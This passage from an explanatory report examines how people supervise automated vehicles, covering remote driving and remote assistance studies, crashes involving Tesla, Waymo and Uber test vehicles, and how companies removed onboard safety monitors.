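Even with no delay, a remote driver would know less about the car's surroundings than someone sitting in it. They don't feel the car tilt, slide or bump against a kerb, and they may not hear a horn or a shout. A flat image makes it hard to judge the distance to a post or a fence. Cameras cover only part of the scene, and without peripheral vision the driver may not notice something approaching from the side. Glare and darkness make the picture worse.

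Remote drivers may also not know what happened before they took over. Someone who has driven down a street knows about the child behind the parked van and the drop beside the road. According to Tesla's letter, its remote staff connect to a car only when software assigns them a request for help. They may therefore start with a stopped car in an unfamiliar place and have to work out why it stopped before they can move it safely.

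Better displays can restore some of the missing information. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, report a field test in which 18 people, mostly university students, drove a car-sized vehicle around a course in a car park. The course was about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. The drivers had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave around obstacles and halt at a line, and they did the whole course three times with different displays:

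- The camera view had a front image with side images next to it.
- The lidar view showed the surroundings from above and behind the vehicle, as points measured by a laser scanner.
- The combined view put the front camera image beside a bird's-eye view made from the laser points.

Drivers rated the combined camera and lidar view most usable, at 77.9 out of 100, against 64.7 for cameras alone and 51.1 for lidar alone. The choice of view had a smaller effect on driving, as the averages for one lap show.

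| Display | Time | Collisions with obstacles | Distance from the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Lidar | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Cameras and lidar | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

The only significant difference in driving performance was that drivers were faster with the combined view than with lidar alone. The detailed results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that drivers were also significantly faster with the combined view than with cameras alone. The collision counts do not support Kuczma and colleagues' claim that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", because drivers hit slightly more obstacles with it than with cameras alone, and none of the differences in collisions was significant. The test does show that drivers prefer a bird's-eye view next to the camera image, and that it may help them judge where the front of the vehicle is.

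The drivers hit more than one obstacle per lap on average with every display, even though they had practised until they felt comfortable. They sat beside the course and used a dedicated radio link that sent video with at most 25 ms of delay, although the researchers did not measure the delay of the whole system. Most had little or no experience of remote driving, and professionals would presumably do better, but manoeuvring a vehicle through tight spaces by video appears to be difficult even with a good connection.

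### How developers limit the risk

The simplest protection is a low speed limit. At 10 mph, a car stops in less than 1.5 metres once its brakes act, and it would hit an obstacle with a ninth of the energy it would have at 30 mph. A low limit also leaves more time to notice a mistake.

Another protection is to hand over control only when the car is stationary. Before the car moves, the remote driver can look around and a computer can check the connection and the car's systems. A remote driver therefore cannot save a car that is about to crash, but with several hundred milliseconds of delay, they could rarely do so anyway.

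A connection check shows only that the link has worked so far, and the link may fail a second later. Neumeier and a colleague therefore proposed planning routes along roads where the network performs well enough. This makes a failure less likely, but developers still need to decide what the car should do if the link fails.

One way to handle a lost connection is the "free corridor", a method from 2011. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reviews it along with later versions. The remote driver must keep clear the strip of road that the car would need for an emergency stop, and if the link fails, the car brakes within that strip. On the assumptions used in the table of stopping distances, the strip would be 1.4 metres long at 10 mph, 13 metres at 30 mph and 60 metres at 65 mph, plus the distance the car covers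 before it detects the failure.

The corridor protects only what is in front of the car. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking this way was unsafe because a rear-end collision was too likely. A car that stops in its lane may also block a railway crossing or be hidden just past a blind bend.

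Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule in their May 2026 paper. Remote driving should be possible only in conditions where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself if the link fails. They give the example of an automated car that needs a remote driver to get through a construction site. If the connection drops while the car is among the workers and barriers, the car's ADS would have to take over. It can't be relied on to find a safe place to stop there, because it was not designed for construction sites.

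Under the proposal, remote driving has its own operational design domain. In one example, the ADS can drive on a highway only in dry weather, but a separate system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop in rain as well. A remote driver may take over when it rains, because the car can still stop safely if the link fails. Neither system can handle snow, so the car must not drive in snow, even if a remote driver could see well enough to continue.

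With this approach, safety no longer depends on a mobile network that the car's manufacturer doesn't control, but remote driving becomes less useful for extending what an automated car can do. Companies want remote drivers for the places their software can't handle, and the rule excludes any such place where the car can't stop safely. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to meet their requirement would count as Level 4 automation, so a company would have to solve a hard automation problem before it could use remote driving to make up for the limits of its software.

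That objection is serious, but it does not rule out the concept. A system that only has to stop the car safely has an easier job than one that has to complete the journey, because it doesn't need to find a way through an unusual road layout. However, it still needs to perceive people and vehicles reliably in the conditions that the ADS could not handle. The paper describes a concept with examples and does not test a working system, so it does not show how much easier the job is.

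### Tesla's three low-speed collisions

Tesla uses several of these protections in its last-resort remote driving. According to its letter of March 2026, remote staff can take control only at or below 2 mph, and the car enforces the 10 mph limit. Elsewhere the letter gives a stricter rule, that direct control can start only when the car is stationary. Software also limits acceleration, and it checks connection quality and vehicle health before accepting commands. The letter does not give Tesla's latency or explain what the car does if the link fails during a remote drive, though Senator Markey had asked about both.

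Companies with automated vehicles have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* says that Tesla kept the descriptions in its reports confidential until May 2026. The reports that are now public include three collisions in which a person was driving the vehicle remotely.

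In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

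The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A remote driver was recovering a Model Y that had stopped on a dead-end residential road when the car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. The collision damaged property but injured nobody. Tesla's report on it was the company's first to list the driver as remote in the designated field, so a search of that field alone would miss the two Austin crashes.

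Markey had asked Tesla to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter to him, although both Austin collisions had already happened. It wrote that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets.

All three cars had started from a standstill and were travelling within the 10 mph limit when they crashed. If that limit already applied in 2025, it kept the impacts slow but did not prevent them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a connection failed. The fence, the barricade and the stump were all stationary, so the remote drivers needed to know where they were and how close the car was to them, but did not need to react quickly.

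Delay may still have contributed. At 8 mph, a car covers just over a metre in 300 ms, which could be enough to mount a kerb instead of stopping at it. The car in Houston would have covered only 27 centimetres in that time, so a lack of depth perception or a poor view of the ground is a more likely explanation there. A driver on board might also have missed a stump hidden in grass. The published accounts don't include what the remote drivers saw or how long the delay was, so they aren't enough to separate these causes.

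The two collisions in Austin also happened with a Tesla employee in the car. That person could presumably see the fence or the barricade directly, but the accounts don't say whether they tried to stop the car.

Three collisions show that trained remote staff, driving slowly, can hit stationary objects while recovering a stuck car. How often this happens is unknown, because Tesla does not publish the number of remote drives. If there were 30 such drives, one in ten ended in a reported collision, but if there were 30,000, one in 10,000 did. Electrek acknowledges that no rate can be calculated, but remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. That would be true of any driver, however good, because crash reports leave out drives that end without a crash.

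Comparing remote drivers' collisions per mile with those of ordinary drivers would make remote drivers look worse than they are, because they take over in places where the software has already got stuck. It would be fairer to compare them with employees who travel to similarly stuck cars and drive them out in person. That comparison would also have to include the risk to passengers and other traffic while a stuck car waits for the employee.

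### Remote driving as a planned service

Tesla's remote drivers drive rarely and start where something has gone wrong. Remote driving has a stronger case when a company plans the whole journey around it. Vay, based in Berlin, develops and operates vehicles that people drive remotely with a steering wheel and pedals. A driver who controls the car from the start of a trip has seen the road leading up to any difficulty, and driving remotely every day gives far more practice than doing it as a last resort.

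A company that works this way can also check its roads in advance. Ole Hans, a Vay employee who co-wrote the May 2026 paper, published a procedure for this with colleagues in 2023, which Brettin and colleagues summarise. Before adding a new area, the company examines the roads there, including their speed limits. It then uses a model to predict connection failures, because proving statistically that failures are rare would take an impractical amount of network measurements. Next it tests whether the connection, the vehicle system and the remote drivers are ready for the area. After launch, it monitors for changes. If it finds one, the vehicle enters a minimal risk state until the company has reassessed the area.

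This deals with several of the problems in the Tesla cases. The remote driver works in an area the company has already examined and tested, and the company can turn down areas where the connection is poor. But losing the link is more dangerous for a service that drives through city traffic than for a car creeping out of a dead end, because other vehicles are more likely to be close behind.

The 2023 procedure focuses on geography and connection quality. In the later paper, Hans and his co-authors argue that network planning cannot guarantee a connection, so the vehicle must also be able to reach safety on its own. The two approaches complement each other because good planning makes connection failures rare and the vehicle limits the harm when one occurs.

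Brettin and colleagues give no figures for how far Vay's cars have driven or how often they have crashed, so Vay's case depends on its method. Such figures would be more useful than Tesla's crash reports, because a company whose drivers control the car for whole trips can count both its remotely driven miles and its collisions, and so calculate a crash rate.

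## How does remote assistance work, and what if the advice is wrong?

Remote assistance can work over a connection that would be too slow for remote driving, because the ADS keeps driving while the assistant thinks. But the assistant can be wrong, and the car may act on the mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus, requested help, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus.

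### One request from start to finish

Waymo set out its procedure in its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. A typical request goes like this:

1. The ADS meets a scene that it finds ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the question to a free agent with the right certification. Checking whether a cabin is clean requires a different certification from suggesting a path around an obstacle.
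3. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer or a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps control of the car and keeps trying to settle the question by itself.
4. If the agent's advice arrives in time to be useful, the ADS compares it with current conditions, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent goes back into the pool and waits for a request from another car.

On average, the advice arrives within "a matter of seconds" of the request. In an example from Waymo, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

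Waymo wrote that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This is plausible, since a van blocking the lane may drive off while the agent is still looking at it. It also means a count of requests overstates how often people influence the cars. If the cars send 1,000 requests and resolve 900 before an agent answers, agents can affect at most 100. But Waymo gave no percentage and did not report how often the ADS resolved requests correctly. The remaining requests are probably harder than average, so an agent who does well on routine questions may do worse on these.

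A separate group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What six companies allow

Apart from Tesla, all the companies that replied to Markey limit their staff to assistance. The table summarises how these six describe their arrangements.

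| Company | What remote staff may do | How the ADS treats their input |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice when it sends a request, such as at an unusual road closure | Acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Must validate each suggestion; can reject, adjust or delay it |
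| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop at an emergency scene | Checks its surroundings again at the moment of execution |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual or ambiguous situations | Overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Waymo | Answer questions, check cabins and suggest paths; specially trained staff may prompt a short 2 mph movement | Can reject suggestions and refuse unsafe paths |
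| Zoox | Monitor the fleet; when asked, assess a scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to carry out the guidance |

All six describe the human contribution as information, advice or guidance, but its effect varies. An agent who confirms that a cabin is empty has little influence on how the car drives. A May Mobility agent who approves an unusual manoeuvre has more, because the approval removes a restriction on the ADS, which then carries out a manoeuvre it might not have attempted otherwise.

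Waymo's 2 mph tool comes closest to remote driving. It is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, and at that speed the car needs about 11 seconds to cover 10 metres. Moving that slowly is dangerous, but so is staying in the lane, so the tool may well reduce risk. As of February 2026, however, Waymo had used it only in training, so there was no record from real traffic to confirm this. The tool lost most of its purpose in November 2026, when Waymo suspended service on interstate highways nationwide after California banned its cars from the state's freeways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

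### When delay matters

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists the latencies that the companies gave in their letters and later correspondence. Each figure is the time information takes to travel one way, either from the car to the agent or back.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
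| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms from agent to car | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla supplied neither figure. Markey's office argues that the spread is a safety concern. It cites the 300 ms limit from Neumeier's simulator study, but that study tested only remote driving. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

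An agent's thinking time usually matters much more than network delay. If an agent needs five seconds to study a scene and answer, the whole exchange takes 5.3 seconds from a US centre at Waymo's typical latencies and 5.5 seconds from one abroad, about 4% longer. The office also worries about a car that suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, when "every second — or millisecond — counts". If the car has half a second to avoid a crash, no agent could help, even over a perfect connection. The ADS has to avoid the crash alone, and Waymo wrote that it does not design its requests for that purpose.

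The age of the information when the car acts on it matters most. An answer about a fallen tree will still be true ten seconds later, but one about a traffic officer's hand signal may not be, so the ADS needs to check whether the scene has changed. A moving car also has less time to use the advice, since at 30 mph it covers 67 metres in five seconds. Motional avoids much of this problem because its cars usually request help when stationary or moving very slowly.

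The published latencies also don't include the wait for a free agent, which can matter even when the car is safely stopped. In the Austin shooting that Axios covered, the ambulance crew needed the road cleared quickly. A car that blocks the road while it waits two minutes for advice may delay someone's treatment.

Several companies design their cars to pull over if the connection fails. Markey's office concludes from this that the cars rely on timely human information. The design shows that the companies are reluctant to run a service without remote help, but not that a car that can find a safe place to stop needs a person to avoid a collision in the next few seconds. The office's argument is stronger when a car loses its connection somewhere that stopping is dangerous.

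### The school bus in Austin

The details of the Austin case come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. It was daylight and clear, and the road had two through-lanes in each direction with no divider.

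An unoccupied Waymo car approached the stopped bus from the other direction, in the left eastbound lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none crashed.

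The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The three cars that drove between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms, or the agent may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that nobody had to stop. The agent may also have misread a clear picture or pressed the wrong button.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay of 150 ms is unlikely to explain the mistake, because the bus was already stopped when the car sent its question. To mislead the agent, the video would have had to be frozen or several seconds old. The office also asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence. The agent was working in Michigan, so the case is not evidence about Waymo's staff abroad.

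By early December 2026, the NTSB had published neither a probable cause nor any recommendations from the investigation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the work could take 12 to 14 months, so it would finish in early 2027. The investigation also covers other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

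### A separate fault in the software

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car passed close to students who were getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a fault of this kind to an August 2025 software release. The ADS has features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. While a car waited for a bus, the ADS could then classify the car as blocking the bus and move it to clear the way. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes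 clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

The incident on 12 January came eight weeks after that correction. The new rule applies to a bus with flashing lights or an extended arm, and the car in Austin had sent a person a query about whether it was facing such a bus. If the ADS accepted "No", it had no reason to apply the rule. This is an inference from the two documents, but it shows how a software correction can work as intended and still fail if a person gives a wrong answer.

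NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, and NHTSA wants to determine their causes. Some could be due to wrong answers from agents and others to software errors. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

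### Can the ADS reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their ADS would not follow dangerous advice, and his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. But their promises differ. Zoox made a very broad one, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its ADS can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. In Austin, the road past the bus may have been physically clear, so the incident does not contradict Waymo's statement about paths. It does show that the ability to refuse a blocked path offers little protection against a false answer to a question.

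If an agent draws a path through a parked car, the ADS can detect the car with its own sensors and reject the path. This check is a real safeguard because the agent's mistake concerns something the ADS can measure independently.

Suppose the ADS cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active and requests help from a remote assistant. To reject a wrong answer, it would need good evidence for the right one, but it requested help because that evidence was weak. It can still compare the answer with whatever evidence it has, and how it combines the two strongly affects the outcome.

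For illustration, suppose that agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time. If the ADS initially puts the chance of active signals at 50%, a "No" reduces it to 1%. If it starts at 90%, the same "No" leaves a chance of about 8%:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

An ADS that combines the answer with its own estimate would have a reason to keep waiting in the second case, while one that replaces its estimate with the answer would drive on in both cases. Waymo has not said publicly which approach its software more closely resembles.

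Even a 1% error rate may be too high when children are crossing the road. Waymo told CBS News that its cars deal with thousands of school buses every week. If the cars asked remote agents about 1,000 buses with active signals in a week, agents who were right 99% of the time would give about ten wrong answers.

A car that wrongly passes a school bus can still brake for a child it detects, as Waymo pointed out in the recall report. It added that its sensors had stayed fully functional and that no collisions had occurred. But waiting for the bus protects children better, because some step out too late for any driver to stop. In Santa Monica, the Waymo was travelling at only 17 mph and braked, but it still hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

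### Possible remedies

The companies mostly try to prevent wrong answers by training and checking their staff. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. The certification body TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. These measures may reduce errors, but Waymo has not published how often its agents are wrong. The company also measures agents by correctness and handling time, so an agent who is unsure may feel pressure to answer quickly.

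For questions where a mistake could injure someone, the ADS could ask two agents and stay stopped if they disagreed. Both agents would see the same picture, so they would sometimes make the same mistake. If each were wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors came from pictures that would mislead anyone, both would be wrong in about 0.5% of cases, half the error rate of a single agent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. A second opinion would therefore help more if the second agent saw a different camera angle or several seconds of video, and did not know the first agent's answer. It would take up another agent's time, so a company would probably reserve it for a few kinds of question.

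In Austin, a single prompt covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arm would make the answers more informative. If the agent replied that there was no stop arm but the ADS had detected something like one, the car could wait and ask again.

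The ADS could conservatively treat any likely school bus as active until its own sensors showed otherwise. Cars would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. Waymo's feature for keeping clear of priority vehicles addressed a real problem, even though it later contributed to the recall. Staying still therefore works best as a default where moving wrongly would do much more harm than waiting, as it would beside a bus loading children.

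**Limits on what an answer can authorise.** A company could let any agent make a car more cautious but require more evidence before an agent made it less cautious. For example, an answer telling the car to wait for a school bus would take effect at once, but an answer telling it to go would count only if the ADS found no sign of a stop arm. Permission to proceed could also expire after a few seconds, or as soon as the scene changed. Such limits would make assistance less useful, since companies employ agents partly to correct an ADS that is too cautious. The limits could therefore depend on the stakes, so that a single agent could still clear a car to drive over an empty bag.

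No test results have been published for any of these remedies, and without Waymo's error rates it is hard to say which would prevent the most mistakes. A company can also keep its cars out of the situations where a problem occurs until it has fixed it. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. It told CBS News that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is documented proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars.

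## Who supervises a vehicle in testing, and when is that person removed?

A developer usually starts testing with a person ready to take the wheel, moves that person further from the controls as the software improves, and eventually runs the vehicle with nobody assigned to watch it. After each change, there are some errors a person can no longer correct. Putting safety drivers back in Waymo's cars, as Koopman suggested, would have returned the cars to an earlier stage of testing.

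### The usual stages

The table lists the stages in their usual order. The response times are rough estimates for a supervisor who is paying attention.

| Stage | What the supervisor can do | Errors they can still catch | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed course | Take over or end the test | Almost any; a missed error hits a dummy or a barrier | Matters least, because there is no public traffic |
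| Safety driver | Steer, brake and accelerate | Most visible driving errors, including ones that need a swerve | About a second with hands near the wheel |
| Safety monitor away from the controls | Order a stop or call for help | A blocked road or an obstacle seen well ahead, but not an error that only steering can fix | A second or more, plus the time the vehicle takes to act on the order |
| Following car | Warn the company, or stop the vehicle if it has a remote stop | Drifting or a missed red light, but often not what is directly in front of the vehicle | Probably several seconds |
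| Continuous remote watching | Order a stop, or drive if the system allows it | Whatever the cameras show, while the link works | A second or more, plus latency in both directions |
| No dedicated supervisor | Answer requests for help | Problems that the ADS, a passenger or a bystander reports | Seconds to minutes |

A vehicle travelling at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so a safety driver can prevent some crashes that a person in a following car could only report. Companies can skip testing stages, combine them or return to an earlier one, as Tesla and Aurora have done.

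### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

As a test vehicle's software improves, its safety driver has less to correct and mostly watches, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, trace this finding back to studies of radar operators in the 1940s. People watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance levels off over the next 30–90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of a monotonous task.

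Drivers supervising a partly automated vehicle rarely see anything they need to respond to. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis in which one vehicle on real roads needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is five to eight hours between interventions.

Better software can therefore make a supervised test more dangerous for a while. Suppose an ADS makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses 1% of them, so one error goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times better but the bored driver now misses 20% of its errors, one goes uncaught every 50,000 miles. The test would be safer than before if the driver missed fewer than 10%, but a developer can't assume that a driver who supervised an earlier version well enough will do so after the software improves.

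Researchers have also measured how long people need to take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval between the vehicle's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. They cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Among 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system that allows only the average time will not give them long enough to take over.

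In a simulator experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people took over driving in 18 scenarios that differed in visibility, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how that vehicle accelerated. Their average reaction time was 3.12 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 63 metres. None of the three factors changed it significantly.

A driver can grab the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7–20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. A distracted driver who looks up and swerves after three seconds may not know what is in the next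 lane. The main advantage of having a safety driver is that someone who has watched the road throughout already has this information.

The takeover studies measure response time from the moment the vehicle issues a takeover request. Their results are therefore optimistic for a safety driver, whose hardest job is to catch errors that the ADS hasn't detected. Even when the vehicle issues a request, the driver doesn't always have enough time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found in road tests of two vehicles that takeover requests came only about half a second before the vehicle left its lane.

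### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

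| Time before impact | What the ADS did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2–2.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 s | Found an object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
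| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steered left, at 39 mph |

The ADS detected Herzberg early enough to respond but did not identify that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was moving. Uber had also not designed the ADS to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect this.

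Two emergency braking functions could have helped. The first was part of Uber's ADS. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had the ADS wait one second after detecting an emergency. The ADS would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the ADS would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber relied on the operator to step in during the one-second delay, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

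The second function was the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. It switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

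With both functions not working, only the operator could prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2–4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on the operator's account throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

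Uber could have discovered this, because its cars had cameras that faced the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissing nine and retraining the others. Yet it mostly checked for phone use only after someone had reported a possible violation.

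Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note what the software did. After a new tablet made the notes easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg and discouraged the operator from watching television.

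The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. It treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She also chose to watch a programme, but McWilliams and Ward found that attention declined even when they excluded studies in which drivers did other tasks.

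A developer has to deal with both operators who look away from the road and operators who watch it while thinking about something else. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car, limited time in the driving seat to four hours a shift, and added a new camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera is good at catching drivers who look at their phones. The second person and the shorter shifts probably do more to reduce wandering thoughts, which a gaze-tracking camera can miss.

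### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In its San Francisco Bay Area service, which began that summer, the employee sat in the driver's seat. A monitor in the passenger seat could intervene but could not steer as a safety driver can. A monitor was on board in both of the Austin collisions that happened under remote driving.

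In December 2025, Tesla tested cars in Austin with nobody in the front seats. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that passengers were riding with no monitor "in the car", as Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said only a few cars ran this way, alongside a larger fleet with monitors.

Observers saw another Tesla following some of these rides. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose. If its occupants were watching for errors, Tesla was still using a supervisor, only in a different car, and Musk's wording would still be accurate.

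By August 2026, monitors seem to have largely disappeared from Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the fleet there appeared to be operating fully autonomously, after slow progress. This tentative conclusion applied only to Austin, so it does not show whether monitors still rode in Tesla's cars in other cities, such as Houston.

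Tesla announced on 3 September 2026 that its fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), the total had been 380,000 in late July, so the fleet drove more than half of those miles in about six weeks. In this count, which is Tesla's own, "unsupervised" means without a monitor in the vehicle, even if a car was following behind or staff were watching remotely.

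### How Waymo and Aurora removed theirs

In 2017, Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driving seat, at first with an employee in the back. It opened driverless rides there to the general public about three years later, in October 2020. Tesla went from its first passengers to its first rides without a monitor in seven months. Whether Tesla moved too early or Waymo too slowly depends on how well each system drove when the company removed the person supervising it, so it can't be judged from these timelines alone.

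Aurora put its observer back in the driver's seat. When its driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, an observer rode in the back. Weeks later, the truck manufacturer PACCAR pressed for that person to sit behind the wheel while the trucks used prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Aurora said there was no safety or technical problem. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that a spokesperson said observers could sit in any seat because they didn't interact with the truck while it drove itself.

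If Aurora's description is right, the observer was not a safety driver, and moving them to the driver's seat changed little about how the truck drove. PACCAR evidently saw some value in the move. Whatever their instructions, a person behind the wheel could at least try to act if a prototype part failed. In assessing Aurora's driverless miles, whether an observer ever touched the controls matters more than where they sat.

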